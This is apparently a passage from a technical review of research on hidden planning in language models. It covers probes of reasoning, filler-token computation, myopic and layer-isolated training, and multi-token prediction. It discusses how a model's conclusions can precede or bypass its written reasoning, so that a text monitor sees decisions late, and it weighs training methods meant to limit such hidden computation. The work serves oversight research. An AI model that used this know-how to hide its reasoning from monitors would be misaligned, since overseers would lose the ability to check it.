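Changing activations avoids some of these problems but creates others. An intervention can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and steering at an influential position may change the output even if the network does not normally store a plan there. The most convincing evidence comes from combining several tests, as Jenner and colleagues did for chess.

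### How far ahead models plan their written reasoning

Planning a rhyme requires predicting about ten words ahead, but written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's activations at the start of its reasoning already indicate where that reasoning will lead. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is similar to a logit lens but is trained to predict further ahead. It passes the activations at one token and one layer through a small trained network, then uses the model's own output matrix to make a prediction.

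They applied it to 12 tasks, including general-knowledge questions, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They expected the trained model to show about as much planning as such tasks could produce.

The clearest result came from the Parity task, in which the model has to say whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model that planned far enough ahead could compute the answer before writing anything. After the model had counted each of the three digits before the last, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The probability rose only after the model had counted the last digit, to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for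 Qwen3-32B.

A weak probe could also produce this pattern, but the models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. When Xu and colleagues made the models answer Parity questions without written reasoning, accuracy was close to chance, so the models evidently needed the written steps.

Tele-Lens also found little foresight about the reasoning text. For the next two tokens, its top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks with very formulaic reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic horizon". Their probe reads one position at a time and could miss a plan spread over several, so the result is stronger evidence against a plan in any single vector than against one in the whole model.

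The probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning, by contrast, on easier questions that tested common sense and general knowledge. But its predictions were less accurate than the model's own immediate answers, so Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a finished plan.

Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They used a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, interrupted the model to make it answer, and gave the text so far to a separate language model to monitor whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

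On MMLU, a test of mostly factual questions, the probe and the interrupted model often gave the final answer long before the monitor could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went over the four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

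On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor improved together as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which they gained accuracy was 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU, so its written reasoning on hard questions revealed less of what the probe could detect than DeepSeek-R1's did.

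An early answer probably depends on both routes. Layers retrieve it while the model processes the question, and later positions can then access it through attention. An overseer reading the text can therefore see a decision later than the model reaches it. But most MMLU questions require recall, so this is better evidence of hidden conclusions than of long chains of hidden steps.

### Harder problems and deeper layers

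If a model carries out hidden multi-step work across successive layers, problems with more steps should take more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) with short stories about family relationships. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Other stories required up to ten steps. The answer was always a single token, so the model could not write out its reasoning.

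Curth and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where the correct answer first appeared. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier on easy stories than on hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and answered poorly at every length. Patching experiments also showed that information about each relationship began to move to later tokens at an earlier layer when the story was longer. The researchers call the evidence from pretrained models limited.

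Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task gave clearer results. Answers to harder stories emerged at later layers, and the models began to combine relationships partway through a story, at later relationship words such as "brother", before the question had appeared. This is planning across both layers and positions. The training loss covered only the final answer, so every improvement in the computation at earlier tokens came from an error at a later token.

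Along with this gain, the models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Adjusting only the attention weights preserved general language ability and worked on longer stories, but the logit lens then showed little difference in depth between easy and hard problems. Curth and colleagues suggest that having to predict ordinary text restricts which layers a model can use for extra steps. A layer-local objective would add to that restriction, since each block would also have to make a good prediction of its own.

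*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures the number of hidden steps more directly. It uses planning problems in which shortcuts do not help, so any accuracy above chance has to come from several steps of computation within one forward pass. Both small transformers and large language models discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested. However, small transformers trained on gradually harder problems did much better, planning at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave much of the architecture's capacity for hidden planning unused.

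### Computation behind meaningless text

Hidden computation can also take place while a model processes text unrelated to the problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to solve a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit sequences, and the model must determine whether any three of them have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. A version that had to answer immediately failed on long lists, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy.

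The dots carry no information, but each one gives the model another column of activations. Pfau and colleagues describe a solution in which one layer adds a different pair of inputs at each dot's position. The next layer checks whether a third input completes the sum, and attention then gathers the results at the answer token. A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that such tokens would not help if they came before the problem, because a token cannot attend to later tokens.

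Here the model defers computation to later positions and does a few layers of work at each one. Filler tokens can help it check many combinations at once, but they cannot replace written reasoning when each step depends on the result of the last, because extra positions do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

The model did not easily learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix the examples containing dots with others that wrote out the sums of pairs, showing the model how to divide the problem into independent parts. Training on written reasoning that adapted its steps to each problem, as people's reasoning usually does, did not teach the model to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens like these on common tests.

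Later models do gain from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer mathematics problems immediately and added either a sequence of numbers ("1 2 3" and so on) or extra copies of the problem. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with either addition. Nonsense Latin worked as well as counting. Greenblatt also measured the effect in Claude Opus 3, released in 2024.

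The gains were larger on generated arithmetic problems, but they varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Immediate answer | With counting to 100 | With ten copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
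| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The changes for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2's gain from counting are all small enough to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with counting but better with repeated problems, so irrelevant text can also disrupt a model. Greenblatt notes that the additions might help only with arithmetic, which many of the competition problems also involve. The experiment measured only answers, so it did not show what the models computed at the extra tokens.

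If the models do use those tokens for calculation, the results are useful only at a later position, so training that blocks gradients between positions should remove most of the incentive to do this. But filler accounts for a small part of what these models can do without writing out their reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems without filler. When the prompt contained five copies of each problem, it solved about half of those it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes.

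## Experiments that stop a model from preparing for later tokens

Filler tokens can help only a model that does useful work at positions where the next token is easy to predict. Ordinary training rewards such work because errors on later tokens flow back through attention. Wu and colleagues trained transformers without this reward and measured how much worse they predicted text. Their method leaves the layers connected, unlike strict isolation of single layers. But strict isolation also removes nearly all the reward for preparing for later tokens, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how much that loss alone would worsen prediction.

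### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model's activations at one token often contain information about tokens further ahead. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes features that only later tokens need, such as the sine of a number that has no bearing on the current output. The second is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need. For example, a model might retrieve Charlotte Brontë's name at the word "author" because her name is often the next token, and later positions could then use it too.

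Training a model without gradients between positions does not reward pre-caching, which means computing features at one position only because they help predict later tokens. The model still leaves breadcrumbs, which are features that help predict the next token and also happen to be useful later. Its lower accuracy compared with an ordinarily trained model therefore measures how much pre-caching improves prediction.

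### How myopic training works

Attention at position i compares a query from that position with the keys of all positions up to i, then uses the resulting weights to combine their values. In myopic training, the keys and values of earlier positions come from detached copies of the earlier vectors, which hold the same numbers but which backpropagation treats as constants. The output of one attention head at position i is then

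$$\tilde y_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\Big(e^{q_i\cdot k_i}\,v_i+\sum_{j<i}e^{q_i\cdot \tilde k_j}\,\tilde v_j\Big)$$

where q, k and v are queries, keys and values, a tilde marks those computed from detached copies, and Zᵢ makes the attention weights add up to one.

The exact definition of a myopic model imagines that the current position could use different weights from the earlier ones. Let ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) be the expected loss at position i when all earlier positions use the weights θ̃ and position i uses θ. The weights θ̃ are myopic if changing them only at the current position cannot reduce the total loss:

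$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach and the lowest loss that any weights can reach:

$$\min_{\tilde\theta\in\mathbb M}\sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta)\;-\;\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$$

Here 𝕄 is the set of all myopic weights. Wu and colleagues prove that training with detached copies leads to myopic weights under certain conditions, including that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a real neural network does not have this shape, so comparing two trained models gives only an estimate of the gap.

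They also define a local myopia bonus for a single trained model with weights θ*:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_i\big[\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\big]$$

The bonus is how much the loss would fall if the model used the current position only to predict the next token, with everything it computed at earlier positions left unchanged. A large bonus means that preparing for later tokens makes the model's current predictions noticeably worse.

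### A task that needs preparation

The artificial task with sines shows what happens when preparation is essential. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the first layer of a two-layer transformer does not compute the sines in advance, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

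The table gives the error divided by p, because nearly all the error comes from positions where the switch is 1. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. The second column, which follows from p, gives the chance that at least one of the next ten positions will need a particular sine.

| p | Chance that a sine is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
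| 0.1 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero, and no better at p = 1. Models trained normally learned to compute sines in advance even when about nine in ten would never be used. Linear probes confirmed this by showing that the activations encoded the sine of the current number after the first layer, and those of earlier numbers only after the second. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

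### The gap on ordinary text

Ordinary text turned out to need much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens. The versions differed in what the current position could obtain from earlier ones:

| Model | Information from earlier positions | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations trained for current and later predictions | 3.28 |
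| Myopic | Activations trained only for their own predictions | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Activations from the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Unable to look back | None | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. Using earlier activations lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model kept 1.93 nats (94%) of that benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from breadcrumbs. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02 nats, so the ordinary model lost very little accuracy on current tokens.

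On a sample of text from books, the myopic model did better at the start of a passage, where there was little earlier computation to use, but it soon fell behind. Because the training passages were only 64 tokens long, the experiment cannot show whether the gap would keep growing over thousands of tokens.

Wu and colleagues then compared ordinary and myopic training on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

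This result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned them rather than training from scratch because their 10 million short sequences were too few for the larger models. Features for later tokens that the models learned in ordinary training could survive myopic fine-tuning if they did not harm current predictions, which would make the gap too small. The larger models might also have needed more training to adapt to the new objective, which would make the gap too large.

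### Multiplication with extra zeros

A model that cannot pre-cache should gain nothing from filler tokens. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 architecture to multiply, with each digit as a separate token. They wrote numbers backwards and padded them with zeros to a fixed length, so with a length of four, 73 became "3 7 0 0". The zeros come after a number's digits, so the model can use those positions to work on digits it has already read.

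Both kinds of training produced models that multiplied short numbers perfectly, but the ordinary model did better on harder problems. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, it answered 99% of problems correctly, compared with 26% for the myopic model. With the lengths reversed, the ordinary model scored 51% and the myopic model scored 41%.

The filler test used numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, but the myopic model's accuracy on such pairs fell from 39% to 5%. Being unable to calculate at the zeros would explain why the myopic model didn't improve, but not why it got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. The ordinary model improved despite the same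 longer input, which is better evidence that it used the zeros for calculation.

Wu and colleagues mention safety as a possible use of myopic training. A model might be easier to understand if it used everything it computed in a forward pass to predict the next token. But the myopic model could multiply three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps, so a model can still do a fair amount of hidden computation when predicting only the next token.

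### Why a small gap does not rule out planning

The myopia gap compares the best losses that two kinds of model can reach. If it is small, models can predict nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model trained in the ordinary way might still pre-cache. Wu and colleagues show that the gap equals the harm to later predictions minus the benefit to current ones. A gap of 0.12 nats could result from 0.13 nats of harm and 0.01 of benefit, or from 0.52 of harm and 0.40 of benefit. In the second case, an ordinary model would devote a lot of its capacity to later tokens.

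GPT-2's small local bonus suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly worsened its current predictions, but it doesn't show that the model prepared little. Oesterheld argued in the debate over janus's post that current and later predictions conflict because capacity is limited. A model with capacity to spare could prepare for later tokens without making its current prediction worse, and its local bonus would be zero. If a myopic model could also reach the same loss by another method, the gap would be zero too, even though the ordinary model planned.

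Averages can also hide the rare cases that an overseer may care about most. If one token in a hundred depends on a plan, and removing the plan raises the loss on that token by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats. Neither measure covers planning within a single forward pass, which myopic training still rewards.

### What later experiments add

In the closest thing to a replication, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on short children's stories. Over ten random seeds, the average loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the one in GPT-2.

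The two gaps are not directly comparable, partly because Rofin and colleagues used much smaller models and only 1,000 training steps. Their intervention also seems stricter. Wu and colleagues let an error at a later position train the key and value weights applied to earlier vectors. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after those weights are applied, which would prevent the later error from training what the weights extract from earlier positions. Some of the 0.76 nats may therefore come from the model making poorer use of earlier positions, rather than from the loss of pre-caching.

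The myopic models still learned grammar: probes identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in the myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a token's position in the original story than it did for grammar.

A second task shows more clearly what myopic training prevents. The model reads ten random tokens and then has to produce the tokens that most often followed "A" among them. In the natural solution, one layer records which token came before each position, and the next layer looks for positions that came after an "A". Myopic models could not learn the task, because a record of the previous token is useless for predicting random tokens. In ordinary text, the previous token usually helps predict the next one, so a myopic model may learn to record it anyway. This could be one reason the gap for GPT-2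 was so small.

Blocking gradients between positions also leaves circuit sharing in place. Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and traced which gradients led it to represent the state of each square. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, the error on the next move did not clearly contribute. Pre-caching contributed some and, by the central estimates, circuit sharing contributed several times more. This was a single training run on an artificial task, but it suggests that features useful for later tokens could remain common after myopic training.

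Rofin and colleagues switched off thousands of features, one at a time, in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features with unusually delayed effects more often concerned code, mathematics or the structure of the text, so an average over ordinary prose could understate how much pre-caching matters for programming.

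Rofin and colleagues also trained a simple linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from a single vector. It relied less on features with delayed effects than on features that helped immediately. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a linear map can show only which information is easy to extract from one vector, and later positions might use the delayed features in more complicated ways.

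### Training a model to look further ahead

Multi-token prediction changes the incentive in the opposite direction. During training, the model predicts not only the next token but also one or more tokens after it. If ℓᵢ,ₖ is the loss on predicting the token k places ahead from position i, the total loss is

$$\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\ell_{i,k}$$

where λₖ sets the importance of each distance. With K = 1, this is ordinary training. With a larger K, information about later tokens reduces the loss at position i directly. Blocking gradients between positions would then no longer remove the incentive to look ahead.

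*Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared next-token and multi-token training on small GPT-style models. In one task, the prompt listed, in random order, the connections between numbered points, and the model had to write the path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths of six points, next-token training reached 60% accuracy and multi-token training reached 85%. On paths of four points, the scores were 92% and 88%, a difference within the variation between runs.

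To study planning inside the models, the researchers compressed groups of activations into short codes. They measured how much information the prompt's code contained about the model's state when it wrote each later token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this amount fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth later token, and multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly. On the path task, the amount stayed high for later points. For short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, which may mean that the models worked backwards from the goal.

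Next-token training therefore produced some planning when the task called for it, and multi-token training strengthened it only modestly. The measure shows that two sets of activations are related but not that one causes the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the activations to check whether the models used the information.

In a much larger experiment, Zhou, Shang and colleagues at Baidu (*ECHO*, 2026) trained models with 10 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, on 600 billion tokens. Many multi-token prediction methods, including the one used for DeepSeek-V3, attach a separate module for each extra prediction. ECHO instead reuses the model's final layer. It combines that layer's output with the next token and passes the result back through the layer to predict the token after that. The errors on more distant tokens therefore train a layer that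 the model also uses for next-token prediction.

With three extra predictions, ECHO scored 2.6 points higher on reasoning tests and 2.2 points higher on code than a model with three separate modules. It scored 2.2 points lower on multiple-choice knowledge tests, and its average over all 14 benchmarks was about one point higher. With one extra prediction, ECHO's average lead was 0.5 points, and 0.8 points when both models were trained again. ECHO led on reasoning and code both times, but its small lead in mathematics became a small deficit the second time.

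These gains are not direct evidence of more hidden planning. Nearly all the reasoning gain with three extra predictions came from one test, BBH, on which ECHO scored 50.0 and the other model 40.2. The BBH prompt has the model write out its reasoning. Scores on the other three reasoning tests, which allow no written steps, differed by less than a point. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of multi-token training, so their results also do not show how much either improves on ordinary next-token training.

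ECHO's results show a problem with judging abilities by prediction loss. Zhou and colleagues compared the next-token losses of five models, which were all within 0.006 of one another. The model with the lowest loss scored about a point lower on the benchmarks than ECHO with three extra predictions. A small myopia gap could likewise hide a larger drop in ability on particular tasks.

### What this means for larger models

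The myopia gap grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, but no replication appears to have tested larger models. Current models differ from Pythia in many ways besides size, so extending the trend to them would be guesswork. Some recent models perform better with filler tokens, which is consistent with growing use of pre-caching but does not measure it.

In Monea and colleagues' models, the conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones did not clearly grow with model size, up to 1.7 billion parameters. The myopia gap could still grow if larger models can prepare more for later tokens without harming the current prediction. In that case, the local myopia bonus would become a less useful warning sign as models grow.

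Commercial developers are also moving away from myopic training. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 both use multi-token prediction, which can speed up generation in addition to any gain in quality, because the model can use the extra predictions to draft several tokens and then check them all at once. A developer who adopted myopic training would have to give up this speedup or get it another way.

Murphy, in a LessWrong post, expected fine-tuning with human feedback to make language models less myopic, because it trains them on whole completions rather than single tokens. The simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient of each chosen token's log-probability by the reward for the whole answer. Every token therefore gets credit for the final result, even if stop-gradients block every path through attention. A model that was myopic after pretraining could still learn to choose tokens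 for their later effects.

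## Training blocks of layers in isolation: what is lost

Wu and colleagues blocked gradients between positions and left the layers connected. In October 2026, Moon and colleagues measured what is lost when gradients are stopped between blocks of layers instead, in language models with 125 million and 400 million parameters. They wanted to spread training over many weakly connected computers, and a block that learns from its own loss does not have to wait for gradients from the computer that holds the next block. Their results are the best available estimate of how much worse a language model predicts text when its blocks learn in isolation.

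### How the blocks learn

The smaller model has 12 layers and the larger one has 24. The researchers divided each into two or four blocks of equal depth and put a stop-gradient at every boundary. The last block uses the model's output head, and each of the others learns from an auxiliary head that the researchers discard after training. The finished model therefore has the same architecture as an ordinary one and takes the same amount of compute to run.

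They compared three head designs. The simplest is a small feedforward network followed by a matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. The second puts a complete transformer layer, including attention, in front of those two components. The third is the same as the second, except that the first block's head also predicts the token after next, with equal weight on the two predictions.

The researchers trained all versions of a given model size on the same amount of educational web text, 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller size and 7.5 billion for the larger. They then measured the loss on new text, using only the last block's prediction.

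### The size of the gap

The ordinary models had losses of 2.771 nats at 125 million parameters and 2.418 at 400 million. The table shows how much isolation added:

| Parameters | Blocks | Feedforward head | Head with a transformer layer | Same, with two-token prediction at the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125 million | 4 | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
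| 400 million | 2 | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400 million | 4 | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

With the best design, the larger model lost 0.027 nats when cut into two blocks, so it gave the correct token about 3% less probability on (geometric) average. With four blocks, it lost 0.062 nats, or about 6%. For comparison, the larger ordinary model beat the smaller one by 0.353 nats, though it also had more training text.

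Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap for every design at both model sizes. With four blocks, the gap was smaller at 400 million parameters than at 125 million, but with two blocks it was slightly larger at 400 million for two of the three designs. Each configuration used a single random seed. Two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.0025 nats, so most of the differences in the table are too large to be noise.

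The closest measurement of strict isolation, with one layer per block, comes from Laskin and colleagues, who trained small transformers on 50 million short sequences each. Moon and colleagues list the best losses from that work. A four-layer model reached 3.62 with ordinary training and 3.76 with isolated single layers. A six-layer model reached 3.62 and 3.80. Strict isolation raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.18 nats in these models, which are far smaller than any in commercial use.

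Overlapping blocks, which also train each layer to be useful to the one directly above it, reduced the gap to 0.04 nats in the four-layer model and 0.06 nats in the six-layer one. Most of the benefit of end-to-end training in these models therefore came from coordination between adjacent layers. Deeper models could depend more on coordination between distant layers, since four or six layers leave little room for it.

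### Why the later blocks add so little

Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss on each block's predictions during training. When every head predicted only the next token, the loss curves for the four blocks almost coincided. The first block, which has only three layers in the smaller model, predicted nearly as well as the whole stack. This is representation myopia, in which each block behaves like a complete next-token predictor and does little to prepare representations for the blocks above.

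Adding a transformer layer to the heads lowered all the curves but did not separate them. The larger heads seem to predict better from what each block has computed, but they do not help the later blocks contribute more.

The later blocks could still be doing multi-step work, because the curves are averages over all tokens. A block that greatly improved the prediction for one token in a thousand, such as the answer to a two-hop question, would hardly change its curve.

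### Looking two tokens ahead

Isolated blocks may do worse because they aren't trained to predict far enough ahead. Training them to predict two tokens helped only when limited to the first block. In the four-block model with 400 million parameters, adding two-token prediction to the first block reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats. Adding it to the first three blocks, with less weight on the second token at each successive block, increased the gap to 0.086 nats.

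Moon and colleagues suggest that an early block has many layers above it that can use broad information about upcoming text. Near the output, they suggest, few layers remain to use that information, and predicting the second token competes with predicting the next one. The next-token losses fit this account. When all three blocks of the smaller model had a two-token target, the first block put three-quarters of its weight on the second token and had a next-token loss of 3.087, while the third put a quarter of its weight there and had a loss of 2.858. With next-token targets alone, the blocks' losses hardly differed.

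Contrastive training, another forward-looking objective, failed badly. It trains a block to pick out its own later activations from a set of alternatives. In the first version, the block could do this by recording each token's position in the text, and the final output reflected almost no knowledge of language. The researchers changed the alternatives to prevent this and added back the next-token loss. The block then solved the contrastive task by combining a token's position with a rough fingerprint of the document. In the smaller model, this raised the gap for a single cut to 0.154 nats, larger than the gap for three cuts with the simplest head.

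The 0.062-nat increase in loss is too low an estimate for anyone using isolation to limit planning, because that design rewards the first block for looking further ahead. With next-token targets and a transformer layer in each head, the increase is 0.075 nats, but the attention in the heads still rewards preparation for later tokens. Removing that attention raises the increase to 0.112 nats, and each block still contains six layers that are trained jointly and can learn to depend on one another.

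### What the heads cost

All these comparisons use equal amounts of text but different amounts of computation. At 400 million parameters with four blocks, the auxiliary heads increase training computation by 27% with the simplest design, 39% with the transformer layer and 48% with two-token prediction at the first block. At 125 million parameters, the increases are 57%, 78% and 97%. A developer who used the same extra computation for ordinary training could train on more text and reach a lower loss, so the gap at equal computation would be wider than the table shows.

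Much of the extra compute goes to scoring the whole vocabulary at every head. The vocabulary stays the same size as the model grows, so each head's share of the total roughly halved from the smaller model to the larger one. But strict isolation would need many more heads, one on each of the 23 layers below the top in the larger model. The simplest head adds 9% to that model's ordinary training compute, so 23 of them would add about 207%, roughly tripling the total.

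In return, isolation saves memory, because each computer stores activations for only one block and its head. For the four-block, 400-million-parameter model, peak memory per computer fell from 29.2 gibibytes to between 14.5 and 15.8. Communication between blocks also halves, because no gradients travel back.

### Two explanations of the gap

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that lower layers learn cleaner features when the layers above them learn at the same time. Let s stand for x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and suppose a network has to learn

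$$s+0.1\,(s+x_3^2)^2$$

A good solution computes s in a lower layer and uses the result in a higher layer to build the complicated term on the right. But a lower layer that trains alone tries to fit the whole function with the simple expressions available to it. It might settle on

$$s+2\sqrt{0.1}\,x_1^2x_3^2+0.1\,x_3^4$$

which mixes in x₃, a variable that the simple part does not contain. When both layers train together, the higher layer gradually accounts for the complicated term. The remaining error no longer contains that term, so the lower layer stops trying to fit it and drops x₃. If each layer instead has to fit the whole function through its own head, the correction never happens.

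Their theorem describes how this improvement depends on depth. Let αⱼ be the size of layer j's contribution to the target, with smaller contributions from higher layers. If the first ℓ layers together fit the target with error ε, the squared error in the features of any layer j among them is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_j^2}$$

As training adds more layers, αₗ₊₁ shrinks, and so does the possible error in the lower layers. The theorem covers a restricted family of networks and functions. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training succeeds on these functions, but only conjecture that training one layer at a time would fail.

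Their experiments with image classifiers agree with the theory. In moderately wide networks, training one layer at a time stopped improving accuracy after about the third layer. In another experiment, they trained only the first layer of the image network AlexNet until it stopped changing. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved further.

This mechanism requires little planning for later layers. According to the theory, most of the benefit comes from subtracting what the higher layers already explain, and the network's skip connections can carry the smaller remaining error directly to lower layers. A lower layer improves because it no longer has to do the whole job, even if the error contains no information about what a higher layer needs from it.

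*Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* offers a different explanation, that isolated blocks throw away information later blocks need. The researchers trained a 32-layer image classifier to recognise ten kinds of object. Its error rate was 7.4% with ordinary training, 16.1% with four isolated blocks and 24.6% with sixteen. They also attached simple classifiers to each layer and found a pattern much like representation myopia. Classifiers on the first isolated block predicted far better than those on the same layers of an ordinary network, but later blocks added little, and the ordinary network eventually overtook the isolated blocks.

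To estimate how much useful information remained at each layer, the researchers trained a new network to classify images from that layer's output. In the ordinary network, the estimate stayed constant across all layers. In the networks trained in isolated blocks, it fell within the first few blocks, and later blocks cannot recover lost information. Both kinds of network have skip connections, which carry earlier content forward much as a residual stream does, so such connections may not fully protect a language model from this loss either.

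The proposed remedy is to train each block so that its output can be used to reconstruct the original image as well as to classify it. With four blocks, a better auxiliary head reduced the error rate from 16.1% to 11.5%, and adding the reconstruction loss reduced it further to 8.6%. Early blocks did best with little emphasis on classification, while later blocks benefited from more. This resembles the language-model result, where a broader target helped at the first boundary but hurt at deeper ones.

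No one has directly tested either explanation in language models. The nearly identical loss curves fit either one, but the benefit of two-token prediction at the first block somewhat supports the idea that isolated blocks discard information. Both mechanisms could also operate at once.

Earlier work on images shows that the design of the heads matters a lot. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) trained a network one layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next. With heads that had no hidden layers, the network beat AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With deeper heads, an 11-layer network matched the accuracy of the same network trained end-to-end. But deep heads also restore some of the cooperation that isolation removes. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly argue that this method still performs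 what they call hierarchical learning because of its auxiliary networks.

### Whether width can close the gap

If isolated layers discard information because they lack room for it, wider layers should help. Mansur and Zylberberg tested this in October 2026 with image networks that learned without labels. Making a four-layer network 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points with layer-by-layer training and 8.0 with end-to-end training. Making an eight-layer network 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12.0 points with layer-by-layer training and 0.1 with end-to-end training.

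Part of this convergence came from end-to-end training getting worse. In one run at the greatest width, its accuracy peaked about a quarter of the way through training and then fell by two points, while accuracy with layer-by-layer training stayed near its peak. The eight-layer network trained end-to-end still had the higher peak at every width tested. The researchers chose the training settings to suit end-to-end training, so the settings do not explain the gains from layer-by-layer training.

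It is unclear whether the same would happen in language models. The four-block gap in Moon and colleagues' experiment shrank as the model grew, but the larger model had both wider layers and twice as many per block. If width helps, isolating blocks could reduce performance less in wider models. A wider layer would also have more room for information that its own prediction does not need, which later blocks could learn to use for several steps of work.

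### Are the lost nats lost planning?

Moon and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, so they did not show that the gap measures how much planning isolation removes. Several other results suggest that it doesn't. If it did, a developer could use the same number to judge both the benefit and the drawback of isolation.

Training blocks in isolation also makes image classifiers less accurate, and it more than tripled the error rate in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*. Recognising an object takes many layers of processing but no preparation for future events, so poor early features can evidently reduce accuracy a great deal whether or not a task involves planning.

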